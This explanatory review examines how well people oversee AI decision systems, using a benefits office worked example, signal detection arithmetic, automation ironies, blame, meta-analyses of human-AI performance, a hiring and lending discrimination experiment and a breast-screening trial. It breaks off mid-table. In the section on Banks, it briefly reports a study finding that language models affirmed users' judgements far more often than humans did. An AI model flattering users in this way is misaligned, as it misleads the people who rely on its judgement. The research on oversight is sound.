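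Seeing the system's output first can also distort judgement, because people then notice the evidence that agrees with it. One remedy is for the overseer to reach a view before seeing the output. In the benefits office, the caseworker would assess the claim himself and then compare his assessment with the software's, which would take up much of the time the software was meant to save.

Intention is the hardest condition to design for. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on co-design workshops, combines the four conditions with research on what makes work satisfying. It concedes that an interface may not stop someone with bad intentions, but suggests that motivating work makes good intentions more likely.

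### Layers of oversight and the cycle within each

A caseworker can meet all four conditions and still see only one file at a time. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) therefore describe oversight as the work of an organisation. They judge it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, which is the strongest of the three promises an organisation can make. Their framework came out of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues reported on the seminar in *Challenges of Human Oversight*.

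The framework separates a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer contains the job, the AI system, any people who use it, and the organisation's rules for the work. The oversight layer has its own task, people, rules and sometimes software, such as a warning system. The layers describe roles, so one person can belong to both. A radiologist who uses an AI tool to find bleeding on head scans works in the task layer, and moves into the oversight layer when she corrects the tool and reports a pattern of mistakes.

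Gaube and colleagues argue that the oversight layer usually needs at least three parts. The hospital examples in the table are theirs, and the last column shows the same parts for the benefits office.

| Kind of oversight | What overseers watch | Hospital | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Single outputs, before they do harm | A radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient | A caseworker changes one recommended refusal |
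| Systemic | Patterns across many cases | A developer notices that the model's performance is drifting and retrains it | An analyst finds 400 refusals based on back payments and asks the provider to correct the software |
| Compliance | Whether the system's use meets legal and contractual duties | A compliance officer uses patient reports to require retraining | A legal officer halts refusal letters that give no reasons |

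Overseers in each part follow the same cycle. They monitor the task, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene, then monitor again to see what changed. Suppose the scan-reading tool reports bleeding where there is none. The radiologist notices the false alarm, judges that it could lead to unnecessary treatment, decides to override it and rewrites the report. Meanwhile, a clinical safety officer sees on a dashboard that false alarms are rising. A governance committee limits the tool to certain patients, and the clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and informs the vendor. The radiologist could not have restricted or suspended the tool alone, and the committee might never have acted if she had corrected the report without telling anyone.

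The cycle can break at several points. Monitoring works only if the relevant signs are available and overseers notice them and interpret them correctly. Intervention works only if overseers are able to act and a suitable action exists with acceptable drawbacks. If a payslip is missing from the screen, a relevant sign is unavailable. If the payslip is there but the caseworker mistakes back pay for a monthly wage, the problem is interpretation, and adding more documents to the screen will not correct it.

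Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims of oversight, each more demanding than the one before. Handover means a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection means the person finds inadequate outputs, including ones that look normal, and decides whether to override them. Synergy means the person intervenes on wrong outputs and leaves good ones alone, well enough that person and system together do better than either would alone. Error detection falls short of synergy if overseers also overturn many correct outputs.

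### Catching errors without adding new ones

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes analysing this trade-off with signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies judgements based on uncertain evidence.

The caseworker reads each file and forms some degree of suspicion about the system's recommendation. Wrong recommendations look more suspicious on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. A correct refusal may involve strange-looking bank records, and a wrong one may look ordinary. The caseworker overrides the system when his suspicion passes some threshold.

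Signal detection theory separates an overseer's sensitivity from their response bias. Sensitivity is how well they can tell wrong recommendations from correct ones. The usual measure is d′ ("d-prime"), which the university tutorial *Signal Detection* describes as an index of how well an observer tells two groups apart. Response bias is how readily they call a recommendation wrong, which depends on where they set the threshold. If they lower it, they catch more errors but also overturn more correct recommendations. Only greater sensitivity can improve one of these rates without worsening the other.

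Suppose the benefits system handles 10,000 claims and gets 2% of them, or 200, wrong. The caseworker has a detection rate of 60% and a false override rate of 5%. He corrects 120 of the errors, leaving 80, but he also overrides 490 of the 9,800 correct recommendations. The office ends up with 570 wrong decisions instead of 200.

The general condition follows from the same arithmetic. Let p be the system's error rate, H the detection rate and F the false override rate. Per claim, the overseer removes pH errors and adds (1 − p)F. He reduces the total only if (1 − p)F < pH, which gives

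F < pH / (1 − p).

With p = 0.02 and H = 0.6, the limit is 0.012 / 0.98, or about 1.2%. Most managers would probably call a caseworker careful if he wrongly overturned only one in 50 correct recommendations, but that rate (2%) is above the limit, so he does more harm than good.

He could try being less suspicious. If the degrees of suspicion in both groups follow normal curves of equal spread, d′ equals z(H) − z(F), where z converts a proportion into a distance along the normal curve. Here d′ is 0.25 + 1.64, or about 1.9. To make the fewest errors, he should override only when a recommendation is more likely to be wrong than right. Since correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, he needs evidence 49 times as probable if the recommendation is wrong as if it is correct. This puts the threshold about three standard deviations above the average suspicion for correct recommendations.

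| Arrangement | Detection rate | False override rate | Errors removed | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overseer | None | None | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Caseworker as described, d′ about 1.9 | 60% | 5% | 120 | 490 | 570 |
| Same sensitivity, best threshold | 13.5% | 0.14% | 27 | 13 | 186 |
| d′ raised to 3, best threshold | 58% | 0.26% | 116 | 25 | 109 |

So even the best threshold cuts errors only from 200 to about 186. The caseworker would override about 40 recommendations in 10,000, and a manager reading the log might conclude that he wasn't paying attention. At the old threshold he would override 610 and look diligent, but nearly triple the number of errors. The number of overrides alone is weak evidence of the quality of oversight.

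The example rests on several assumptions:

- All errors cost the same. If each error he removes would have done more than about 4.1 times the harm of each one he adds, the caseworker with 570 errors reduces total harm after all. A wrongful refusal may well be that much worse than an overpayment.
- Every justified override gives the right answer. This holds for a choice between granting and refusing. If he has to calculate an amount, he may replace one wrong figure with another, and the benefit shrinks.
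- Every false override creates an error. If his alternative is also acceptable, or a colleague catches the mistake, the damage is smaller.
- His rates stay the same from file to file, and the normal curves describe his suspicion well enough.

By the break-even condition, a caseworker who corrects 60% of the system's errors but overturns 5% of its correct decisions reduces total errors only if the system is wrong in more than about 7.7% of cases. This supports selecting which outputs a person reviews, an idea on Sterz and colleagues' list. If a filter sent the caseworker 1,000 suspicious claims containing 160 of the 200 errors, he would remove 96 errors and add 42 at the same rates. That would leave 146 errors in total, including the 40 that the filter missed, which is fewer than he could achieve at any threshold by reviewing every claim. However, the filter would have to be good, and the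 errors it missed would reach claimants with no human check.

Distinguishing sensitivity from response bias also helps evaluators judge remedies. A warning about automation bias might only make caseworkers more suspicious of everything, which shifts their threshold without changing their sensitivity. Showing them the payslip could raise sensitivity. Evaluators can tell these effects apart only by measuring both rates, as the experiments in the next section do.

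Unfairness is harder to handle than inaccuracy because, as Langer and colleagues point out, a person cannot detect unfair outputs until someone has chosen a standard of fairness. One standard might require the same result for any two claimants with the same income and rent, while another might require similar rates of wrongful refusal across ethnic groups. The caseworker could sometimes check the first by comparing two files, but the second requires evidence from many files, so that check belongs to systemic oversight.

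### Bainbridge's ironies

Reducing risk gets harder for the overseer as the system gets more accurate. If the system's error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, the highest tolerable false override rate falls from 1.2% to 0.12%, and the caseworker meets a mistake only once in 500 files. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described a similar problem in process plants and aircraft.

Her starting point is that designers automate a process because they consider operators unreliable, then ask the same operators to monitor the automation and take control when it fails. Monitoring between failures erodes the skills they need to take over. An experienced operator can bring an industrial process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Someone who has monitored for years may have become a beginner again. Researchers have since measured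 this loss of skill in medicine. Operators must also take over when something is wrong and the task requires more skill than usual.

An operator who takes over in an emergency also lacks a current picture of the process and has no time to build one. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

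Bainbridge, citing vigilance research from 1950, writes that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when monitoring a system where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also calls monitoring "an impossible task" when an organisation uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough, since the operator then has no sound basis for accepting some of the computer's decisions and rejecting others.

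Caseworkers in the benefits office can also lose their skills, and they too must judge a system that is usually better than they are. A caseworker hired after the software arrived may never have assessed a claim from start to finish. The half-hour limit does not carry over, because it concerns people who watch a display, while a caseworker handles one file after another and can stop to think.

Bainbridge suggests that operators spend part of each shift in manual control or practise on a simulator, and that training cover general strategies, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She wants automatic systems to fail obviously instead of hiding a growing problem. If a process can fail within seconds, she argues that it needs a reliable automatic response, and that it should not be built if no such response is possible and failure would be unacceptable. Her final irony is that the most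 successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

She also warns against artificially raising the computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Her caution is fair, but it applies mostly when errors are seeded constantly. An evaluator who wants only to measure the detection rate can seed a few errors in a limited test.

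### Moral crumple zones

An overseer who cannot prevent harm may still take the blame for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so operators inferred it from another tank and thought there was too much water. They shut off the remaining emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and had kept the reactor running. Less than two weeks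 after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on "human error" in a headline.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, followed a similar pattern. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down, which stalled the aircraft. When its angle became extreme enough, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft. American news coverage concentrated on the pilots.

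Elish does not deny that the pilots made serious mistakes, and she accepts that automation has made flying much safer. She objects to assigning responsibility according to formal authority. US federal rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, even when software does most of the flying. The autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can count as having failed.

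Moral crumple zones do not always form. In the 1980s the radiation therapy machine Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses after technicians typed commands quickly, while its display showed that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish thinks this was partly because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. She chose her cases to explain a mechanism, so they cannot show how common it is. They do give an evaluator a reason to compare what an overseer could control with what the organisation will blame that person for.

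Overseers may see their part differently from the public. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants in a task that ended in a drone crash felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash if they had had no meaningful choice. Sterz and colleagues would also hold a person less responsible under these conditions. An agency that assigns a caseworker to approve recommendations he cannot realistically question may therefore have someone it can blame but who feels detached from the outcome.

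### Green's critique and the replies to it

Blame is one reason why an ineffective overseer can be worse than none. Another is that the promise of oversight can help a flawed system gain acceptance. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight that the policies require. He also found that writing policies as if people could do this legitimises faulty or controversial algorithms and lets agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm.

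In the 2016 Loomis case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, partly because they remained free to disregard it. If judges cannot reliably tell when such a score is wrong, that freedom is a weak safeguard, yet it helped to justify the score's use. Even ideal oversight of each score would leave open whether courts should use scores at all.

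Green therefore proposes regulating institutions through a two-stage review instead of relying on individual overseers. In the first stage, an agency must justify using the algorithm at all and support any proposed form of oversight with empirical evidence. In the second, the public must have a democratic opportunity to review and approve the justification before the agency adopts the system. In the worked example, the first stage would require the benefits agency to show that its caseworkers wrongly overturn fewer than 1.2% of correct recommendations, or that the errors they remove are much more harmful than those they add. Green's point is that few agencies could produce such figures today.

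Sterz and colleagues accept much of the criticism but consider the evidence mixed, because in some studies operators did find errors made by automated systems. They also describe a design that narrows the person's job. The system produces a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a guaranteed minimum probability. If the set has only one answer, the system decides; otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, this was more accurate than letting the person choose freely. The design partly addresses the first flaw Green identified, by giving people work they can do, but not the second, since a more accurate system can still serve a purpose the public would reject.

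In *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, Xie and Cullen (2025) argue that societies should use schools, professional training and lifelong learning to develop people's ability to oversee AI. This could help in the long run, but their measures of that ability are still in development, so an agency could not yet use them to show that its caseworkers are competent.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, agrees with Green that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives, but concludes that institutions should be designed to guard against these failings. Democracies do not assume that officials are able and honest, so they check them through elections, courts and published reasons, and people can trust the government partly because of these checks. Laux would design the overseer's role on six similar principles: justification, periodical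 mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency. In the benefits office, caseworkers might have to give reasons for accepting a refusal as well as for overriding it, hold the oversight role for a fixed term, and decide difficult cases in pairs. The agency could limit their powers, publish their results, and let claimants challenge a failure of oversight in court.

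These safeguards have drawbacks. Collective decisions can weaken responsibility, a risk Gaube and colleagues found when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers. A duty to give reasons may discourage overrides if accepting a recommendation takes less explanation than rejecting it. Laux's principles therefore need testing like any other oversight measure, and they are compatible with Green's demand that an agency produce evidence before it adopts the system.

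Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, thinks this debate pays too much attention to the relationship between one person and one machine. In her account, professionals gain and keep their expertise through other people, so the quality of oversight depends on relationships among the system's users, between users and developers, and between users and the people their decisions affect. For example, a caseworker who mentions an odd refusal to a colleague may learn that the colleague has seen three like it. A developer who hears about all four can look for the cause, and the claimant can explain that the money in question was back pay.

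Banks expects AI to weaken these contacts, because a confident score or a fluent written answer gives professionals less reason to ask a colleague. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than humans did, and users preferred and trusted the models that affirmed them. The study examined what chatbots tell their users, so it may not apply to a benefits system that only recommends decisions. An agency could test Banks's idea by having some offices hold regular meetings about doubtful cases, then comparing their detection and false override rates with those of offices that use the same software but hold no such meetings.

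## Controlled experiments on whether people catch AI errors

In a controlled experiment, researchers know which of an AI system's outputs are wrong, so they can measure whether people correct the errors and whether people and the system together do better than either alone. Many experiments report only overall accuracy, not separate detection and false override rates, so their evidence about oversight is often indirect.

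### People and AI together, compared with either alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. An experiment qualified only if it measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output, as the caseworker does in the benefits office.

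The apparent benefit of AI assistance depends on what it is compared with. Suppose caseworkers alone decide 80% of claims correctly, the software alone decides 90% correctly, and caseworkers using the software reach 86%. The software has helped the caseworkers, but the office would make fewer mistakes if nobody changed its recommendations. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore compared each combination with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Gaube and colleagues call it synergy when the combination does better than both.

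The analysis expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means the first average is half a standard deviation better than the second.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
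| The same, for tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for tasks of creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People working with AI clearly did better than people working alone, but on average they did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. This loss occurred in decision tasks, which include accepting or rejecting a recommendation. The small gain in creative tasks could have been due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

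The largest contrast depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task to begin with. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate it with a study by Cabrera and colleagues, in which an AI was 73% accurate in each of several tasks. Participants who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, so with its help they made four more errors per 100 reviews than the AI made alone. Participants who classified pictures of birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI, which meant 17 fewer errors per 100 pictures than the AI made alone.

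Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This hypothesis fits the idea of sensitivity from signal detection theory, since someone who can identify a bird unaided can check the AI's label against their own judgement. It also agrees with Bainbridge's objection to asking people to check a computer that outperforms them.

Adding a person lowered performance when the software outperformed people, which is also when an organisation has most reason to automate a decision. This is a problem for human oversight, but Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a person who prevents a few very harmful errors may be worth keeping, even if the AI alone is more accurate overall. Results also varied widely between experiments. Sampling error explains only about 2% of the variation in the main comparison, so an organisation cannot assume that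 the average result applies to its own staff and software.

### Experiments with newer systems

Most of the AI in the 2024 analysis was not generative, and results varied with the year of publication. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the supervision of advanced AI, points out that the studies from 2022–23, taken alone, did not show the overall loss. Better systems or better experiments may have been closing the gap.

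A much larger update makes this less likely. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers, judge whether they qualified and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

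The second figure rests on much less evidence than the first. Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also measured the AI alone. The others can be used to test whether AI helps people, but not whether people improve on the AI. When the researchers excluded eight outliers from the 54 experiments, the loss shrank to −0.20 but remained statistically significant.

The automated method may also have introduced mistakes. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. A second AI agent, from a different developer, agreed with 83% of the decisions to include or exclude papers based on their full text. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it lags behind the newest models.

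In the update, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which is a possible lead for designers. In the benefits office, for example, the software might add up regular wages while the caseworker classified every irregular payment. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned subtasks in advance, and their average gain (g = 0.22) was not statistically significant. The link in the update is a correlation across studies that differ in many other ways, and the researchers did not correct for the number of factors they examined.

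### The Joint Research Centre's experiment on hiring and lending

An accurate system can still treat some groups unfairly, and EU law relies on human overseers to reduce risks to fundamental rights as well as errors. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, that tested whether professionals do this. The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

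The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. For the hiring scenario, applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes and completed 61 sums on average. For the lending scenario, they decided how much they would repay on a loan of 100 points that grew to 300. They could repay any amount, including nothing, and chose 108 on average.

The researchers then used these data to train AI models that predicted which applicants would perform well in a job or reliably repay a loan. A "generic" model for each scenario used the applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality, which lowered its measured accuracy from about 92% to 85% in lending and from about 91% to 85% in hiring.

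Finally, each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. 460 professionals chose without AI, 474 received advice from the fair model and 477 from the generic one. Their choices affected real payments. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had completed more sums, and bankers kept what their borrower repaid.

The researchers told users of the generic model that it took gender and nationality into account, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed the marks the model gave each characteristic, which could include a double plus for being male and a double minus for being female.

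This openness had no detectable effect on how much people relied on the advice. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one. They also did not rate the fair model as fairer.

They did not follow either model closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Their choices were also no better with AI than without it.

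| Condition | Hiring: average sums by chosen applicants | Lending: average points repaid by chosen applicants |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 59.1 | 109.1 |
| Fair AI, actual choices | 59.9 | 107.2 |
| Fair AI, if always followed | 61.2 | 114.9 |
| Generic AI, actual choices | 59.9 | 109.8 |
| Generic AI, if always followed | 64.8 | 119.8 |

Without AI, the professionals did about as well as they would have by picking applicants at random. They would have earned more by following the models' advice, but the researchers did not test the models on separate data, so their advantage might shrink with new applicants.

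The professionals ignored much of the advice, but the discriminatory generic model still affected their decisions. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. The fair model removed the preference for women but not German professionals' bias against Italians. With the generic model, Italian applicants became less likely to succeed.

The effect on gender is less clear. In the conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues conclude that the generic model turned discrimination against men into discrimination against women. The summary of the longer report also says that the generic model introduced a bias against women. The report's detailed results are more limited. The generic model made men less disadvantaged overall, and the reversal into bias against women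 appeared among male professionals. The model's marks for gender had only a marginal influence.

In every condition, the more strongly professionals had said beforehand that they preferred women or Italians, the more often they chose them. The researchers also tested whether accurate, unbiased advice could help a prejudiced person discriminate more precisely. For example, a recruiter might accept a man whose work is up to two points worse than a woman's. If an AI correctly scores the woman at 7 and the man at 6, the man gets the job. Without AI, the recruiter might misjudge them as 8 and 5, and the woman would get it. The researchers found no sign of this effect, because preferences had about the same influence with and without AI.

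The professionals' accounts of their own behaviour were unreliable. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than the others to have followed it. Asking overseers in a survey how critically they review recommendations may therefore reveal little about what they do.

Some of these results may be specific to the task. Human resources professionals don't normally hire people to add up numbers for five minutes, and about a third of the professionals who started the study failed questions about how it worked and could not continue. Their low reliance on AI may therefore not be typical of recruiters or loan officers. The more important finding for oversight is that people can reject much of a system's advice and still make decisions that reflect its bias. An overseer would also find this bias hard to notice, since any single choice between a German man and an Italian woman could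 have a legitimate reason.

### What the professionals said

The researchers interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment for an hour each, seven of whom later joined group workshops. The interviewees were generally positive about AI, especially for processing data, but trusted it less with decisions and least with judging what an applicant is like in person. They saw themselves as representing their employer. One said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Some were willing to accept a discriminatory recommendation if it matched their company's strategy.

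Intentions matter here as much as attention. A recruiter who thinks the company wants a certain kind of candidate may notice the system's bias and see no reason to correct it. Most interviewees did not know whether their employer had any organised way of preventing discrimination, particularly by AI systems. They asked for guidance on when to override a recommendation and for feedback on whether their decisions turned out well.

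Several participants thought they could improve on the AI because they could weigh how an applicant's characteristics interact, while the AI merely added them up. Gaudeul and colleagues point out that the models could take interactions into account, and that their own display had encouraged the mistake. The display was meant to make the AI easier to understand, but it showed each recommendation broken down into a separate mark for each characteristic.

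The interviews involved only 13 volunteers, so they cannot show how common these views are, but they suggest why people could ignore advice in one case and accept the same advice in another. After further workshops with 14 experts and with Commission policymakers, the researchers recommended that organisations review overrides for bias and test the fairness of both the AI and the final decisions.

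### Explanations and feedback

Developers often add explanations hoping people will catch more errors, but the pooled evidence is mixed. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from generative AI when it explained its output, but they report this only in comparison with people working alone.

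That gain need not mean that people became better at finding errors. An explanation that only persuades people to accept more of the AI's answers will raise their accuracy whenever the AI is more accurate than they are, but it will also lead them to accept more of its mistakes. Overall accuracy cannot separate these effects.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer a possible reason for the mixed results. They re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found only ten in which participants were told the correct answer after each case.

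In experiments with explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), but that estimate was uncertain enough that there may have been no effect. The difference between the two groups of experiments was 0.60 (range 0 to 0.94). Feedback made no clear difference in experiments without explanations.

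The suggested mechanism is plausible. A caseworker might read that the software refused a claim because of high monthly income. After seeing the correct decisions on a few dozen claims, he could learn that this reason is often wrong when the payslip includes back pay. Without seeing them, he might simply find the explanation convincing.

However, none of the original studies compared otherwise identical groups with and without feedback, and only 24 of the 370 results came from experiments with both features. The finding is a good reason to run that comparison, but it does not yet show that feedback makes explanations useful.

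Feedback would also be harder to provide in a benefits office than in a laboratory. Caseworkers may learn of a wrongful refusal if the claimant appeals, but claimants are unlikely to appeal against an overpayment. To give caseworkers balanced feedback, the agency would have to work out the correct answers for a sample of claims, including undisputed ones.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Some of the best results from combining people and AI come when each answers without seeing the other's answer and a statistical rule combines the two. Berger and colleagues describe the benefits of such combinations as well documented.

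The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than either medical professionals or AI systems alone, because people and AI tended to make different mistakes. Adding even one AI model to a group of people, or one person to a group of models, noticeably improved the results.

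This shows that people can have useful information even when an AI is very accurate. It does not show that a doctor who decides first will then use the AI's answer well, because no doctor in these combinations has to choose between their own answer and the AI's. An agency could borrow the method by having a caseworker and the software assess each claim separately and sending disagreements to a second caseworker. This would preserve an independent human judgement, but it would miss any error that both made, and the agency would have to pay for a full human assessment of each claim.

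### When the model does well and its users do not

A randomised study of medical advice shows how much a model's own score can differ from the results people get when they use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 participants ten medical scenarios and asked them to identify the condition and choose a course of action, such as calling a family doctor. Some were randomly assigned to use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A control group could use any other resource, such as an internet search.

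Doctors helped write the scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain. The three models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. When the researchers tested them without participants, the models identified the conditions in 94.9% of cases, according to The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients*.

People using the same models did far worse than the models alone. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that they identified relevant conditions in roughly a third of cases and chose the right action in at most about 44%. Neither result was better than the control group's. The models alone identified conditions about 60 percentage points more often than the people using them.

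A model has an easier task when it receives a complete scenario than when it depends on a worried person to describe one. The user has to decide which symptoms to mention, understand the reply and recognise which of several suggestions matters. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) also reports that the models tended to give inaccurate and inconsistent information.

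All three models are old by the standards of late 2026. A newer one might ask for the missing symptoms or give clearer advice, which could narrow the gap. Only another test with users could show whether it did. A higher score on medical questions would not be enough, because the gap appeared even though the models in this study scored almost 95% on identifying conditions.

The participants were not overseers, since nobody had assigned them to monitor the models, but the same reasoning applies to oversight. If software reads 95% of benefit claims correctly in a benchmark, the score does not measure how many of the misread claims caseworkers would catch.

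### The limits of laboratory evidence

Errors are usually much more common in experiments than in the systems that organisations use, partly because researchers need many errors to measure how often people catch them. To estimate one person's detection rate to within about ten percentage points, a researcher needs nearly 100 errors. If the system is wrong in 2% of cases, that person would have to review about 4,800 cases. According to Berger and colleagues, the typical experiment in the 2024 analysis had 30 cases per participant. At a 2% error rate, more than half of the participants in such an experiment would never see an error.

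Raising the error rate makes the experiment feasible but can change its conclusion. The caseworker who catches 60% of errors and overturns 5% of correct recommendations adds more errors than he removes at work, where the system is wrong in 2% of cases. In an experiment where it was wrong in 27% of cases, like the AI in the hotel review task, he would look like an effective overseer, removing 162 errors per 1,000 claims and adding about 37. His rates would probably also differ between the two settings, since people have less reason to check a system that is almost always right.

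The stakes are also low. In the Joint Research Centre's study, recruiters earned an average of €6.00 and bankers €4.40 for their decisions, and a rejected applicant lost only a few euros. A real caseworker might check more carefully because a family could lose its home, or might accept a doubtful recommendation because a manager would question an override. Participants in an anonymous online study do not face that pressure from a manager.

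Most experiments are too short to show how oversight changes over time. The typical one was a single session with no practice or feedback. Over several months, a caseworker might learn where the software goes wrong, or stop opening the payslips. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their pooled results do not show how people's skills or learning change in the long term.

Participants also know that researchers are studying them, which may make them more careful than usual. But experiments often deny people information that would help them. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study saw only the characteristics that the AI could use, and some said in interviews that they wanted a CV or details of the applicant's circumstances. In practice, a caseworker who is unsure about a large payment can phone the claimant and ask what it was for.

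## Trials and field studies in medicine and public services

Field studies measure what people do with an AI system in their own jobs, where mistakes affect real patients or families. Some of the best are in medicine, because hospitals can often find out later whether a decision was right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds that among tasks where AI flags something in an image, breast screening and colonoscopy have the strongest evidence of benefit.

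### The Swedish mammography trial

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The second radiologist finds some cancers that the first misses, but reading each scan twice takes a lot of time, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could help decide which scans needed a second reader.

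Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The AI system gave each woman's scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system could also mark suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or above, but radiologists read each scan without the marks before switching them on.

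The system flagged roughly the top 1% of scans as extra high risk. Radiologists were told to recall women with flagged scans for further tests unless the flag was an obvious false alarm. They could refer a difficult scan to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together. The AI never recalled or cleared a woman by itself.

The first analysis covered about 80,000 women, half of them in the AI group. It shows how sharply the scores separated them:

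| AI score | Radiologists per scan | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the score to influence their judgement. In signal detection theory, a radiologist should set a lower threshold for suspicion when one woman in 14 has cancer than when one in 5,000 does. The score therefore worked like the filter in the benefits example, which sent suspicious claims to a caseworker, except that in Sweden a person still read every scan classified as safe.

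*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening in the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
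|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False alarms | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) |
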